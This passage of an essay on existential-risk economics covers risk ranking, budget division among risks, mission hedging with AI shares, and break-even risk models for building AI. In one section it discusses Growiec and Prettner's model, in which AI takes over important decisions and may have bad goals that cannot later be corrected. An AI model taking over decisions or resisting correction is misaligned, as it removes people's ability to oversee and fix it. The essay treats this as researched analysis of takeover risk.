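| 100 | more than 81% |
| Any number, however large | more than 80% |

If a funder thinks only 70 per cent of A's catastrophes would happen in high-potential worlds, B ranks first however good those worlds are. If the share is nearly 100 per cent, the funder only has to decide whether high-potential worlds are more than about four times as good as the others.

Muñoz Morán built a more detailed model for this kind of analysis, in which users can choose how risk and value change from year to year and how long an intervention's effects last. He found that common shortcuts for estimating the value of reducing extinction risk are appropriate only in a few cases, usually when both risk and value stay constant.

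Ranking risks by probability alone assumes that every risk destroys equally good futures on average. That assumption may be accurate enough to give the right ranking when the probabilities are far apart. For example, Ord estimates the existential risk this century at about 10 per cent from unaligned AI and 3 per cent from engineered pandemics. Ignoring overlap, removing the pandemic risk would gain more only if the futures that AI would destroy were, on average, less than 30 per cent as good as those that pandemics would destroy. If AI catastrophes are more common in high-potential worlds, as the usual argument suggests, correcting for the value of the futures lost would increase AI's lead.

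## Dividing resources among risks

Even if AI ranks first, it shouldn't necessarily get all the money. The first million pounds spent on reducing a risk can pay for the most promising projects, while later millions have to pay for less promising ones. At some point the next million would do more good against a different risk. The portfolio approach is to divide resources so that moving money from one risk to another would no longer help.

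### The principle of proportionality

Ord proposes in *The Precipice* that if several risks are equally tractable, or nobody knows which are more tractable, the world should fund each one "in proportion to its contribution to total risk". With his estimates of 10 per cent for AI and 3 per cent for engineered pandemics, AI would get £77 of every £100 spent on the two.

The rule is easy to derive if returns are *logarithmic*, meaning that each doubling of the money spent on a risk achieves the same amount. Going from £1 million to £2 million then does as much good as going from £100 million to £200 million. Let x be the money spent on a risk, and let w measure how much a doubling achieves. The world has a fixed budget and wants to maximise

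w₁ log x₁ + w₂ log x₂ + …

If x pounds are already being spent on a risk, an extra pound gains w/x, where w is proportional to the gain from doubling that spending. If w/x were higher for one risk than for another, moving a pound to it would help, so the best division makes w/x the same for every risk. Each risk's share of the budget is therefore proportional to its w. If doubling the spending on any risk removes the same fraction of it, say a twentieth, then w is proportional to the risk's probability. Each risk's share is then proportional to its probability, which is Ord's rule.

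Ord doesn't give this derivation. A group of critics complained that he states the principle without justifying it, credits it to Cotton-Barratt in an endnote, and seems to have taken it from an article that offers it only as a conjecture. The derivation partly answers them, but it depends on logarithmic returns. Other assumptions lead to other rules:

| Effect of spending on each risk | Best division | AI's share, if the risks are 10% and 3% |
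|---|---|---|
| Every pound removes the same fraction of the original risk | Everything to the larger risk | 100% |
| The fraction removed grows with the square root of spending | In proportion to the square of each probability | 92% |
| Every doubling removes the same fraction of the original risk | In proportion to each probability | 77% |
| Every doubling halves the risk that is left | In proportion to the square root of each probability | 65% |

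The best argument for logarithmic returns assumes that nobody knows, even roughly, how much it would cost to solve a problem. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* considers a problem that people solve completely once they have spent a certain amount, and not at all before then. Suppose that amount is between £1 million and £10 billion, and is equally likely to be in each of the four tenfold ranges between them. Spending £10 million then gives a 25 per cent chance of success, £100 million gives 50 per cent and £1 billion gives 75 per cent. Every doubling adds about 7.5 percentage points, so the *expected* returns are logarithmic even though the actual result is all or nothing.

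This argument fails when people know more about the problem. If any solution requires a £500 million facility, the first £100 million achieves nothing, and dividing a budget proportionally among several such problems might solve none of them. If a slow but reliable method would cost £1 billion, the chance of success jumps when spending reaches that amount. If there is only an even chance that the problem can be solved at all, the expected gain from every pound is half as large.

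Cotton-Barratt argues that whole fields of research also tend to have logarithmic returns, because researchers solve the easiest problems first. As evidence, he notes that American regulators have approved new drugs at a roughly steady rate while spending on drug research has grown exponentially. But he expects returns to be better than logarithmic in very new fields and worse in nearly exhausted ones. He cites a study of scientists' contributions that found square-root returns in young fields. If research on existential risk is still that young, the larger risks should get more than their proportional share.

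The critics also doubt that all risks are equally tractable. They think researchers understand biological risks fairly well and mostly need engineering and regulation to reduce them, whereas nobody knows exactly how AI might get out of control. If doubling spending removed twice as large a fraction of the pandemic risk as of the AI risk, AI's share would fall from 77 to about 63 per cent.

### Weighting the portfolio by potential value

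Ord's rule uses only probabilities, so it relies on the equal-severity assumption. Using value-weighted contributions instead corrects this. In the example with two kinds of world, risk A has a probability of 5 per cent and risk B 8 per cent, so Ord's rule gives A 38 per cent of the money. Their value-weighted contributions are 0.50 and 0.44, which raises A's share to 53 per cent.

The correction changes a budget split more gradually than a ranking, which flips once high-potential worlds are more than four times as good as the others. A's share of the budget is 50 per cent if high-potential worlds are four times as good, 53 per cent if they are ten times as good, and never more than 56 per cent. If ten times is correct and the funder uses probabilities alone, the mistake does only as much harm as losing about 4 per cent of the budget.

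But very speculative worlds can still dominate a portfolio. If a funder divided money among risks A, B and D by value-weighted contribution, 91 per cent would go to D, which had a probability of one in a hundred million but threatened a future worth a billion.

### When catastrophes coincide

Risks can also be correlated with each other, whether or not they are correlated with V. Suppose two risks each have a probability of 10 per cent.

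| Relation between the two risks | Total risk | Total risk after removing one | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 19% | 10% | 9 percentage points |
| Always strike in the same worlds | 10% | 10% | None |
| Never strike in the same world | 20% | 10% | 10 percentage points |

If the catastrophes always coincide, removing one achieves nothing because the other would destroy the same worlds anyway.

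According to *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a list of questions from the same critics, Ord expects most pairs of risks to be positively correlated. He suggests repeating a calculation assuming the risks are independent, perfectly correlated and perfectly anti-correlated, to see whether the conclusion changes. On his estimates of AI and pandemic risk, removing the AI risk raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by 9.7 percentage points if the two are independent, 7 if AI would also destroy every world that a pandemic would, and 10 if they never coincide. Removing the pandemic risk raises it by 2.7, 0 and 3 points in the same three cases. Positive correlation therefore favours work on the larger risk.

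Critics question whether anyone can estimate these correlations reliably, but even quite strong correlations may not matter much. Suppose half of all possible worlds have careful societies that face no risk, and half have careless ones that face two independent risks of 20 per cent each. Each risk has an overall probability of 10 per cent. The total risk is 18 per cent, compared with 19 per cent if the two risks were uncorrelated across all worlds, and removing one risk lowers the total by 8 percentage points instead of 9.

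Making the careless societies careful would gain all 18 points, so the best use of a correlation between risks may be to look for its cause. Ord guesses that about a tenth of this century's existential risk would disappear if people knew that the great powers would not go to war with each other. With a total risk of one in six, that is more than one percentage point, so great-power war contributes more than most of the individual risks he examines. A funder with a separate budget for each catastrophe could easily overlook this risk.

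Potential value can make two risks correlated. Suppose A and another risk each occur in 10 per cent of high-potential worlds and in no others, and are independent of each other within the high-potential worlds. Each has an overall probability of 5 per cent, so if they were independent across all worlds, both would occur in 0.25 per cent of them, but in fact both occur in 0.5 per cent. Risks that increase with V therefore tend to occur together, and they tend to do so in the worlds with the most potential value.

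### Lessons from ordinary prevention

Economists have studied a similar problem for people who face several ordinary losses, such as a flood and a damaged roof. *Optimal Prevention for Multiple Risks* (Courbage, Loubergé and Peter, 2017) finds that when two losses become more likely to coincide, people should spend more on prevention in total. They should also spend more on the measure that cuts its risk by a larger percentage per pound, though they may spend less on the other. This seems to contradict the table above, in which preventing one of two catastrophes gains less when they coincide.

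The difference lies in how much the second loss hurts. Let p and q be the probabilities of the two losses, and kpq the probability of both, so that k is 1 if they are independent and higher if they tend to coincide. Let α be the harm the first loss does if the second hasn't happened, and β the harm it does if the second has. In the model used by Courbage and colleagues, the gain from a small cut in p is proportional to

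α + kq(β − α).

Losing a car hurts people more if they have already lost their savings, so for ordinary losses β is greater than α, and the gain rises with k. After an existential catastrophe, almost nothing is left to lose, so β is close to zero and the gain is approximately α(1 − kq), which falls as k rises.

They also find that if a government makes people spend more on preventing one ordinary loss, those people have less reason to prevent the other. But for existential catastrophes, removing one danger makes protection against the others more valuable, because humanity is more likely to survive long enough to benefit from it.

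The results for ordinary losses may still apply to disasters that humanity could recover from. Suppose the future is worth 100, and a pandemic or a war would each reduce that by 10, but both together would reduce it by 50 because the survivors couldn't rebuild. If each has a probability of 10 per cent, preventing one raises the expected value of the future by 1.3 when they are independent and by 4 when they always coincide. Someone worried that several disasters together would make civilisation collapse should therefore spend more on preventing each one if they are correlated.

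### How people divide a budget

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, tested whether people divide money well when any one of several catastrophes would be fatal. Each of the 2,072 American participants imagined directing an organisation with $100 million to spend on preventing three independent disasters. Participants saw how likely each disaster was and how much spending the whole budget on it would reduce its probability. Their goal was to minimise the chance that at least one disaster happened.

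Because the chances of surviving independent risks multiply, a small increase in one of them raises the overall chance of survival more when humanity is unlikely to survive that risk. For example, if the chances of surviving two risks are 4 and 40 per cent, raising the first to 9 per cent gives an overall chance of 3.6 per cent, while raising the second to 80 per cent gives only 3.2 per cent.

Let s be the current chance of surviving a risk, and a the amount by which spending the whole budget on that risk would raise this chance. The budget should go first to the risk with the lowest s/a. Spending on that risk raises its ratio, and once the ratio equals the next lowest, further money should be split equally between the two risks. Suppose humanity has a 20 per cent chance of surviving one risk and 60 per cent for another, and the whole budget would raise either by 20 percentage points. The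 ratios are 1 and 3, so all the money should go to the deadlier risk. This gives a 24 per cent chance of surviving both, compared with 21 per cent for an equal split and 16 per cent for spending everything on the other risk.

Participants divided the money too evenly. They correctly gave more to risks that money could reduce further, but they gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. Elga and colleagues fitted the same simple formula to people's answers and to the best answers. They found that people gave humanity's chance of surviving a risk only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, and gave money's effect on the risk about four fifths of the weight it deserved.

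Rewording the problem in two ways didn't help participants do better. In one version, they saw the chances of avoiding the disasters instead of the chances of suffering them. In the other, they also saw how many times higher each chance would be if they spent the whole budget on preventing that disaster. About 59 per cent of people given this second version failed a question that checked whether they understood the task, compared with about 34 per cent in the other versions. Elga and colleagues suggest that advisers show decision-makers several complete portfolios, each labelled with an estimate of how much it would reduce total risk.

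A commenter on Elga's EA Forum post about the study objected that the risks in it were unrealistically large. In the paper's main example, the three disasters have probabilities of 98, 91 and 57 per cent, leaving humanity less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of surviving them all. When every risk is below about 10 per cent, adding up the reductions gives nearly the right answer, and Elga agreed that the difference is then modest. With Ord's estimates, a percentage point off the AI risk is worth only about 8 per cent more than a percentage point off the pandemic risk. But for someone who thinks the AI risk is 50 per cent, a point off the AI risk is worth almost twice as much as a point off the pandemic risk.

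Dividing money too evenly could be a mistake even when risks are small. But in the experiment, the last dollar spent on a risk reduced it by as much as the first. Elga and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic. People who usually face diminishing returns may have learned to spread their money for good reason. The participants were members of the public, so policymakers might do better.

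### The world's portfolio and one person's choice

Ord thinks individuals and small groups will probably do best by putting all their efforts into a single risk, even when the world as a whole should divide its resources among several. This is consistent with his rule, because each contribution should be judged by how it changes the world's total.

Suppose the world already spends £30 million on A and £70 million on B. With logarithmic returns and weights of 0.50 and 0.44, the next pound does about 2.7 times as much good if it goes to A rather than B. A donor with £1 million should therefore give it all to A, even though the ideal world portfolio is close to an equal split. The first £49 million of new money should all go to A.

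A worker also has to consider personal fit. A biologist who would be four times as productive working on B should choose B, despite the shortage of money for A. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* raises the possibility that people give too much weight to fit, because some risks may be so much more important than others that it would be worth spending years retraining to work on them.

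Donors also have to consider what other donors will do. If ten donors with £10 million each notice the shortage and all give to A, A ends up with £130 million and B with £70 million. The best division of that total is about £106 million for A and £94 million for B. Even knowing what others spend may not be enough, because two £1 million projects can differ greatly in what they achieve.

### Mission hedging

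Donors who save money for later must also decide how to invest it. The economist Roth Tran (2019), in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, suggests that a charity might benefit from investing in companies whose activities it opposes. If smoking becomes more common than expected, tobacco shares should rise, and an anti-smoking charity that owns them will have more money just when there is more smoking to fight. Roth Tran calls this strategy *mission hedging*.

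Hedging makes sense only if money does more good when the problem is worse. For example, an anti-smoking campaign that persuades one smoker in a hundred to quit helps more people when more people smoke. If the campaign instead persuades the same number however many people smoke, there is no reason to hedge, unless each extra smoker adds more harm than the one before.

A charity that funds AI safety could do more good by investing in AI shares. Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and a pound spent on safety does three units of good if progress is fast and one if it is slow. A charity with £100 million could invest in an ordinary fund, which would grow to £110 million in either case, or in AI shares, which would be worth £140 million after fast progress and £80 million after slow progress. Both investments would be worth £110 million on average, but spending the proceeds on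 safety would do an average of 220 million units of good with the ordinary fund and 250 million with the AI shares.

The calculation has the same form as the one for value-weighted contributions. The average value of a pound (2) times the average amount of money (£110 million) is 220 million, and the other 30 million is the covariance between how much money the charity has and how much good a pound does. The AI shares would still be the better investment even if they were expected to lose up to 5 per cent, as long as the gap between the fast and slow cases stayed the same.

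More capable AI could cause this covariance by making AI companies more profitable and an existential catastrophe more likely. If V is also higher in worlds with more capable AI, preventing a catastrophe there saves more value, so each pound is worth even more.

### Why AI shares may be a poor hedge

The case depends on AI shares rising when AI progress is unexpectedly fast. *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, an essay that uses data up to early 2022, finds little evidence that they do. Across many industries, the correlation between revenue growth and share returns was only about 0.2, and close to zero after subtracting market-wide movements. Shares in chip makers had a correlation of 0.17 with progress on AI tests, barely higher than the 0.15 for large American companies in general.

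The essay also compares hedging with buying a diversified portfolio partly with borrowed money, which offers a higher expected return for the same volatility. In its model, hedging beats a global portfolio only if the correlation with AI progress is at least 0.25 to 0.5, depending on how unpredictable that progress is. The author is 70 per cent confident that AI safety donors shouldn't put more money into hedging, but thinks that those who can't borrow probably should hedge. The data are old, and few companies specialised in AI at the time, so shares might track AI progress more closely today.

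Money also may not do more good when progress is fast, because researchers might have too little time to use it or safety might already be out of reach. If a pound did one unit of good in the fast case and three in the slow case, the AI shares in the example would do 190 million units of good, 30 million fewer than the ordinary fund. Donors would then want investments that do well when AI progress is slow.

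Even if AI is both powerful and dangerous, its makers may not be profitable. *Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* points out that AI shares may crash in the worlds where AI goes badly, which need donations most. One reply is that a crash would more probably mean AI was less capable than expected, making safety work less urgent. But a hedge against catastrophe also has to pay out early enough for donors to spend the money. If AI went from modestly capable to uncontrollable within a few weeks, the shares might not rise in time.

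Investing in a company might also help it to do harm. In the working-paper version, Roth Tran (2017) finds little evidence that ordinary purchases of shares have much effect. She cites a model in which avoiding a polluting company makes it clean up only if environmentally minded investors account for at least 20 per cent of all investment in it. Most charities are far too small to have this effect. However, money spent on existing shares goes to their previous owner, while a start-up can spend the money it receives from investors on development. A donor who hedged by funding a new AI company could therefore add to the danger directly.

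Some charities have other reasons to refuse such investments. Their managers may find them repugnant, and their supporters may stop giving, although Roth Tran found that 64 per cent of American private foundations accepted no donations in 2011. In an American Economic Association article (2019), she also calls mission hedging "a specific strategy for specific foundations". For example, a university that isn't mainly trying to stop climate change has no reason to hedge with oil shares.

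Mission hedging can have a drawback for a funder who divides money among several existential risks. According to a comment on *A generalized strategy of mission hedging*, AI safety is one of the most promising uses of the strategy, but hedging ties a donor financially to one cause. If pandemics turned out to be the greater danger, a donor who had hedged against AI might have less to spend on them than one who had sought the best return.

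Finally, an investment that suits one donor may be dangerous for donors as a group. *Against much financial risk tolerance* discusses the argument that small donors can take more risk with individual investments. If a donor who provides 1 per cent of a field's money loses all of it, the field can still do almost as much. But if a hundred such donors hold the same shares, they could all lose their money together. *Most donors get risk wrong* observes that many donors with AI shares have their wealth in a single company, and that chip and AI hardware shares lost more than $1 trillion in value in one month. Donors to AI safety may therefore already own more AI shares than a sensible hedge would require, and some should perhaps sell.

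## How much risk a technology's benefits can justify

Funders can take an existing risk as given and ask how best to reduce it, but a society's decision about whether to build a new technology changes both the risk and what the future could be worth.

Let V₀ be the potential value of the future without the technology, V₁ its potential value with the technology, and r the probability that the technology destroys everything. If we ignore all other risks, not building it gives V₀, and building it gives an expected value of (1 − r)V₁. Building is therefore better on expected value if

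r < 1 − V₀/V₁.

The right-hand side is the *break-even risk*. If V₀ is 1 and V₁ is 10, the break-even risk is 90 per cent. At a risk of 10 per cent, building the technology has an expected value of 9, compared with 1 for not building it, even though total existential risk rises from zero to 10 per cent. Someone who only wanted to minimise total existential risk would refuse the technology at any r above zero, however much good it could do.

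A technology that makes the future 10 per cent better has a break-even risk of about 9 per cent, and one that makes it twice as good has a break-even risk of 50 per cent. The second figure sounds reckless, and Bostrom (2026) observes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. One explanation is that a life twice as long isn't worth twice as much to them, in which case V₁ is less than twice V₀ and the break-even risk is below 50 per cent. Much of the disagreement about acceptable risk is about how much better V₁ is than V₀, and for whom.

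### What a correlation does to the decision

Nobody knows V₁ in advance, and the risk may be higher in the worlds where V₁ is higher. Let R be 1 if the technology causes a catastrophe and 0 if it doesn't. The expected value of building is then

E[V₁] × (1 − P(R)) − Cov(V₁,R).

A positive correlation between risk and value makes building the technology less attractive than it would be with the same averages and no correlation. Suppose V₁ is equally likely to be 19 or 1, which still averages 10, and the technology has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in the better worlds and none in the others. The average risk is still 10 per cent, but building now yields 8.1 instead of 9. The break-even average risk falls much further, from 90 per cent to about 47 per cent, if all the danger is in the better worlds.

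### The value of waiting

In the simple case, where V₀ is 1, V₁ is 10 and the risk is 10 per cent, building now yields an expected value of 9. If a delay would halve the risk, building later yields 9.5, a gain of 0.5 before subtracting any value lost by waiting. Both risks are far below the break-even risk of 90 per cent, so comparing them with it can establish that the technology is worth building, but not whether to build it now or later.

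How much a delay matters depends on how long a future one cares about. Suppose value comes at a constant rate of 1 before the technology and 10 after it. The delay is then worthwhile if it takes up less than about 5.9 per cent of that future. That is 59 million years for someone who cares about the next billion years, but less than two and a half years for someone who cares only about the next 40.

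Waiting also exposes people to other dangers. If we count only survival, the best time to launch is when another year of safety work would lower the technology's risk by no more than the chance of dying from something else that year. Suppose the risk starts at 10 per cent and falls each year by a tenth of its current level. If the only other danger is an existential risk of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity should wait about 22 years, until the technology's risk is just under 1 per cent. But a selfish person with a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year should launch immediately, because waiting the first year would lower the technology's risk by only one percentage point.

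*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an EA Forum post, finds that even humanity as a whole could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent from superintelligence. It adds that selfish actors should accept more, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. For example, a selfish government that would wait if the risk were 40 per cent might launch once a new technique had cut the risk to 20 per cent.

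### Astronomical waste

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) makes the best-known argument about the losses from delay. It estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. By one estimate, a civilisation could get 10⁴² computer operations a second from each star, while simulating a human brain takes perhaps 10¹⁷. The supercluster could then support 10³⁸ simulated people at once, and every second's delay in settling it would lose about 10²⁹ potential lives. If only biological people count, and each star supports ten billion of them, the loss is still more than ten trillion potential lives a second.

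Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, even though the cost of delay looks like an overwhelming argument for speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of what a civilisation could achieve, whereas extinction loses all of it. Since 1 per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. According to the EA Forum's wiki entry *Astronomical waste*, writers often use the phrase for the loss from extinction, though Bostrom coined it for the cost of delay.

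Bostrom's conclusion depends on counting future lives about as much as present ones. He says it still holds with some discounting of future goods, but not at ordinary discount rates. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, raising humanity's chance of survival from 90 to 91 per cent is worth a delay of only about 13 months.

The argument also depends on counting possible people. On a *person-affecting* view, which is concerned mainly with existing people, extinction in 2003 would have taken an average of 40 years of life from each of about six billion people. Bostrom considers that a huge disaster, but comparable to poverty or disease. If new medicine might let some people now alive survive for millions of years, someone with this view has to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that those people die of old age before it arrives.

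### Trading survival for growth

Economists usually measure a technology's benefits by how much it lets people consume. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) writes that AI's possible gains and dangers are correlated, because AI seems most dangerous in the scenarios where it could raise living standards most.

In his simplest model, each year of running an advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by a proportion g and has a probability δ of killing everyone. People choose how many years to run it, and the survivors then consume at the resulting level forever. Let v be what a year of life is worth, measured in years of consumption. For an average American, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a year's consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. Another year of AI gains g and costs δ × v, so people should stop when

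v = g/δ.

Jones takes g to be 10 per cent, five times the usual American growth rate, and δ to be 1 per cent, a figure he says he made up. With these values, people should stop when v reaches 10. v rises as people get richer, and it rises faster if γ, the rate at which extra consumption loses its value, is higher. Jones gives results for γ values of 1, 2 and 3, and his formula can also be used for the typical estimate of 1.5.

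| γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption at the end, as a multiple of today's | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 8 | 2.25 | 8% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If δ is 2 per cent, g/δ is only 5. Since v is already 6, people should never switch the AI on, whichever γ in the table is right. Nobody can measure δ, but when γ is 1, raising it from 1 to 2 per cent reduces the optimal period of explosive growth from forty years to zero.

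Jones points out that rich and poor people should also disagree. With a γ of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American has a v of 2.5 and should accept an annual risk of up to 4 per cent. Someone who consumes twice the average has a v of 13 and should refuse anything above about 0.8 per cent.

### Longer lives

In Jones's other model, the danger comes only once, when people adopt the AI. He compares the welfare of present and future people with and without AI, giving less weight to later years. His cut-off is the break-even risk with welfare in place of potential value, or 1 − U₀/U₁, where U₀ is total welfare without AI and U₁ is total welfare with it if nothing goes wrong. He assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and people live for 100 years on average.

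| What AI does if it doesn't kill everyone | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises growth to 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Makes consumption infinite immediately | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Raises growth to 10% and doubles lifespans | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Makes consumption infinite and doubles lifespans | 95% | 30% | 27% |

Even infinite wealth justifies so little risk because a γ above 1 puts a ceiling on the value of a year of life. With a γ of 2, a year of the average American's life is worth 6 on a scale where no amount of money could raise it above 7. Infinite wealth would therefore make the year at most a sixth better, and ordinary growth would eventually provide most of that improvement anyway. If γ is 1 or less, there is no ceiling, and people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite wealth, a conclusion Jones finds unappealing.

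The ceiling does not apply to longer lives, because an extra year at the end of a long life can be as good as one at the beginning. Jones says that lower mortality is "in the same units" as existential risk, since both concern how long people live.

Caring more about the future can raise or lower the risk worth accepting. With a γ of 2 and infinite consumption, Jones finds that a much lower discount rate reduces the break-even risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI doesn't lengthen lives, because extinction destroys a future that now counts for more. If AI doubles lifespans, the lower discount rate instead raises the break-even risk from 30 to 91 per cent. This is partly because Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so halving the death rate makes the population permanently larger or faster-growing. Someone who cares about the far future but doesn't think a larger population is better has much less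 reason to accept such a risk.

Although Jones begins by saying that the gains and risks are correlated, he sets the risk, δ, separately from growth. In his tables, an AI that makes people infinitely rich is no more dangerous than one that makes them 10 per cent richer each year. He also leaves waiting out of the model, though he mentions it at the end. Houlden's extension of the model, on the EA Forum, lets people pause AI. A correction to its code in August 2025 showed that some pause is best in certain cases.

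### Paying for safety

People can also lower the risk by spending money. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that somebody will build the AI anyway. The US government values preventing one death at $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to an average American, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3 per cent.

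How much of this people should spend depends on how far the money reduces the risk. In the main version of the model, AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in ten years' time, and safety spending could remove at most half of that risk. Spending one year's entire GDP would remove half of the removable part. If only the welfare of people alive now counts, Jones calculates that people should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67 per cent. If they also care about one future generation as large as their own, they should spend 29.5 per cent.

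Jones then drew the uncertain numbers at random ten million times, with the risk anywhere from zero to 2 per cent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP and was at least 1 per cent in about two thirds of the draws. In a third, it was zero because the risk was too small or too hard to reduce. In the main version, for example, people should spend nothing if the risk is 0.1 per cent rather than 1 per cent.

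The two papers together suggest that building a technology can be justified even when its risk is still worth reducing. A 1 per cent risk is well below the 4.9 per cent that AI-driven growth can justify when γ is 2, but with the same γ, leaving the risk at 1 per cent could be a very serious mistake.

### When the benefit and the danger have the same source

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, connect risk and benefit more closely. They argue that economic growth can explode only if AI takes over the important decisions, because waiting for people to make them would hold everything up. If people stay in charge, they avoid the danger of a takeover but get much slower growth. If AI takes over, its goals may be bad from the start, or they may turn out badly later and be impossible to correct. The chance of doom is

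p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄,

where p₁ is the probability that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, p₂ that it then takes over, p₃ that its goals are bad from the start, and p₄ that goals which start out good can't be corrected later.

Similar chances of doom can go with very different chances of a wonderful future. If these four probabilities are all 50 per cent, the probability of doom is 19 per cent and that of a takeover that goes well is 6 per cent. In another of Growiec and Prettner's illustrations, AI is certain to arrive and has an 80 per cent chance of taking over, but p₃ and p₄ are only 10 per cent. The probability of doom is then 15 per cent, but that of a takeover that goes well is 65 per cent.

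In some of the scenarios, the danger also grows with consumption, through pollution or psychological harm that an AI with fixed goals fails to detect. In one version, the annual chance of extinction is proportional to the logarithm of consumption. If consumption grows by about 20 per cent a year and that chance rises by 0.02 percentage points each year, humanity has about a 78 per cent chance of surviving for 50 years, 37 per cent for a century and 2 per cent for two centuries. Someone who discounts the future heavily might still accept this, because most of the people who would die haven't been born yet.

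Growiec and Prettner find that a planner who cares about human welfare and has realistic risk aversion would pay a great deal to reduce existential risk, and might give up such AI altogether if the risk couldn't be brought to zero. As in Jones's models, this conclusion can change if the value of consumption has no ceiling. Growiec and Prettner also warn that the people who actually make the decisions, such as political leaders and heads of AI companies, may be much less afraid of existential risk than the average person.

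The economist Matt Clancy asks a similar question about science as a whole. He told 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, that each dollar spent on science produces about $70 of value to society, before accounting for dangers. With spending of $360 billion a year, a 10 per cent improvement in science would be worth about $2.5 trillion annually. But faster science may also enable terrorists to engineer a pandemic sooner. Clancy's model takes the chance of such pandemics from a forecasting tournament, and its results depend on how likely the forecasters think it is that new scientific abilities will end civilisation.

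At those figures, a year of science is worth roughly $25 trillion. If we value each of 8 billion lives at $2 million, extinction would cost $16,000 trillion, so a year of science is worth having if it adds less than about 0.16 percentage points to extinction risk. If future generations together matter 99 times as much as people alive now, the limit falls to about 0.0016 percentage points. No forecaster can reliably distinguish risks that small, so the case for faster science may rest on ethical assumptions and guesses even when its ordinary benefits are clear.

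### Superintelligence for people alive today

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for someone with severe heart disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people already die every day.

He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for life. They would then live for another 1,400 years on average. The break-even risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33 per cent.

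These are answers to the choice between now and never. Bostrom also calculates how long people should wait if safety work steadily reduces the risk:

| Yearly fall in the risk, as a share of its current level | Risk now: 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

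A 50 per cent risk is far below the break-even level of 97 per cent. But if safety work cuts the risk by a tenth every year, people should still wait nine years, until the risk is about 19 per cent. At the same rate of progress, someone who cared only about humanity's survival, and faced other existential risks of 0.1 per cent a year, would wait about 38 years, until the technology's risk was just under 1 per cent. So even on the strongest case for building soon, people should wait in many situations, and most of the disagreement about how long to wait comes from disagreement about whose lives count.

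People alive now would also disagree with each other. By the same arithmetic, someone with 10 years left should want to launch at a risk of 48 per cent, and someone with 60 years left at 13 per cent. Bostrom notes that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch, since many of them are old or ill. If ordinary medicine stopped ageing first, everyone could wait longer.

Discounting also greatly lowers the break-even risk. At 3 per cent a year, Bostrom's mortality figures imply a risk of about 44 per cent instead of 97, because most of the 1,400 years are too far away to count for much.

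Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after superintelligence becomes possible, when researchers can study the actual system. In one scenario, superintelligence becomes possible in five years, and a burst of safety progress follows. If the risk is 20 per cent now, the best plan is to pause for about nine months at that point before launching. If people could skip the five-year wait, the best plan would be to do so and then pause for 16 months. This assumes that hurrying adds no danger. In Gan's models of AI companies, by contrast, each rapid step up in capability creates risk.

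A more basic objection is that the calculation treats very different outcomes as equal. Launching an AI that was certain to kill 96 per cent of people and let the rest live for 1,400 years would raise average remaining life from 40 years to 56, but hardly anyone would agree to it. Jones acknowledges that in his own model, similarly, a 10 per cent chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. He says many people think extinction is worse, which could justify lower cut-offs.

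In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI might kill him before he turns 65. In the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's paper, one commenter defends the person-affecting view as one component of a more complex ethics that is worth studying separately. Used that way, the 97 per cent figure is one consideration among several, and Bostrom says that his results don't imply any particular policy.

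### How the models compare

| Work | Whose welfare counts | What determines the risk | What matters most to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom on astronomical waste | Everyone who could ever live, or only existing people | Not the size of the benefit | Whether possible people count, and how much the far future does |
| Jones on growth | Present and future people, with less weight on later years | A fixed number, whatever the growth | γ, and whether AI lengthens lives |
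| Jones on spending | People alive now, in the main version | A starting level that spending lowers | The size of the risk, and how well spending works |
| Growiec and Prettner | Humanity, with less weight on later years | Whether AI takes over and, in some scenarios, how much people consume | Whether the value of consumption has a ceiling |
| Clancy on science | People who gain or lose health and income | Forecasts of what new biology will make possible | The chance that civilisation ends |
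| Bostrom on timing | People alive now | A starting level that safety work lowers over time | The rate of safety progress, and discounting |

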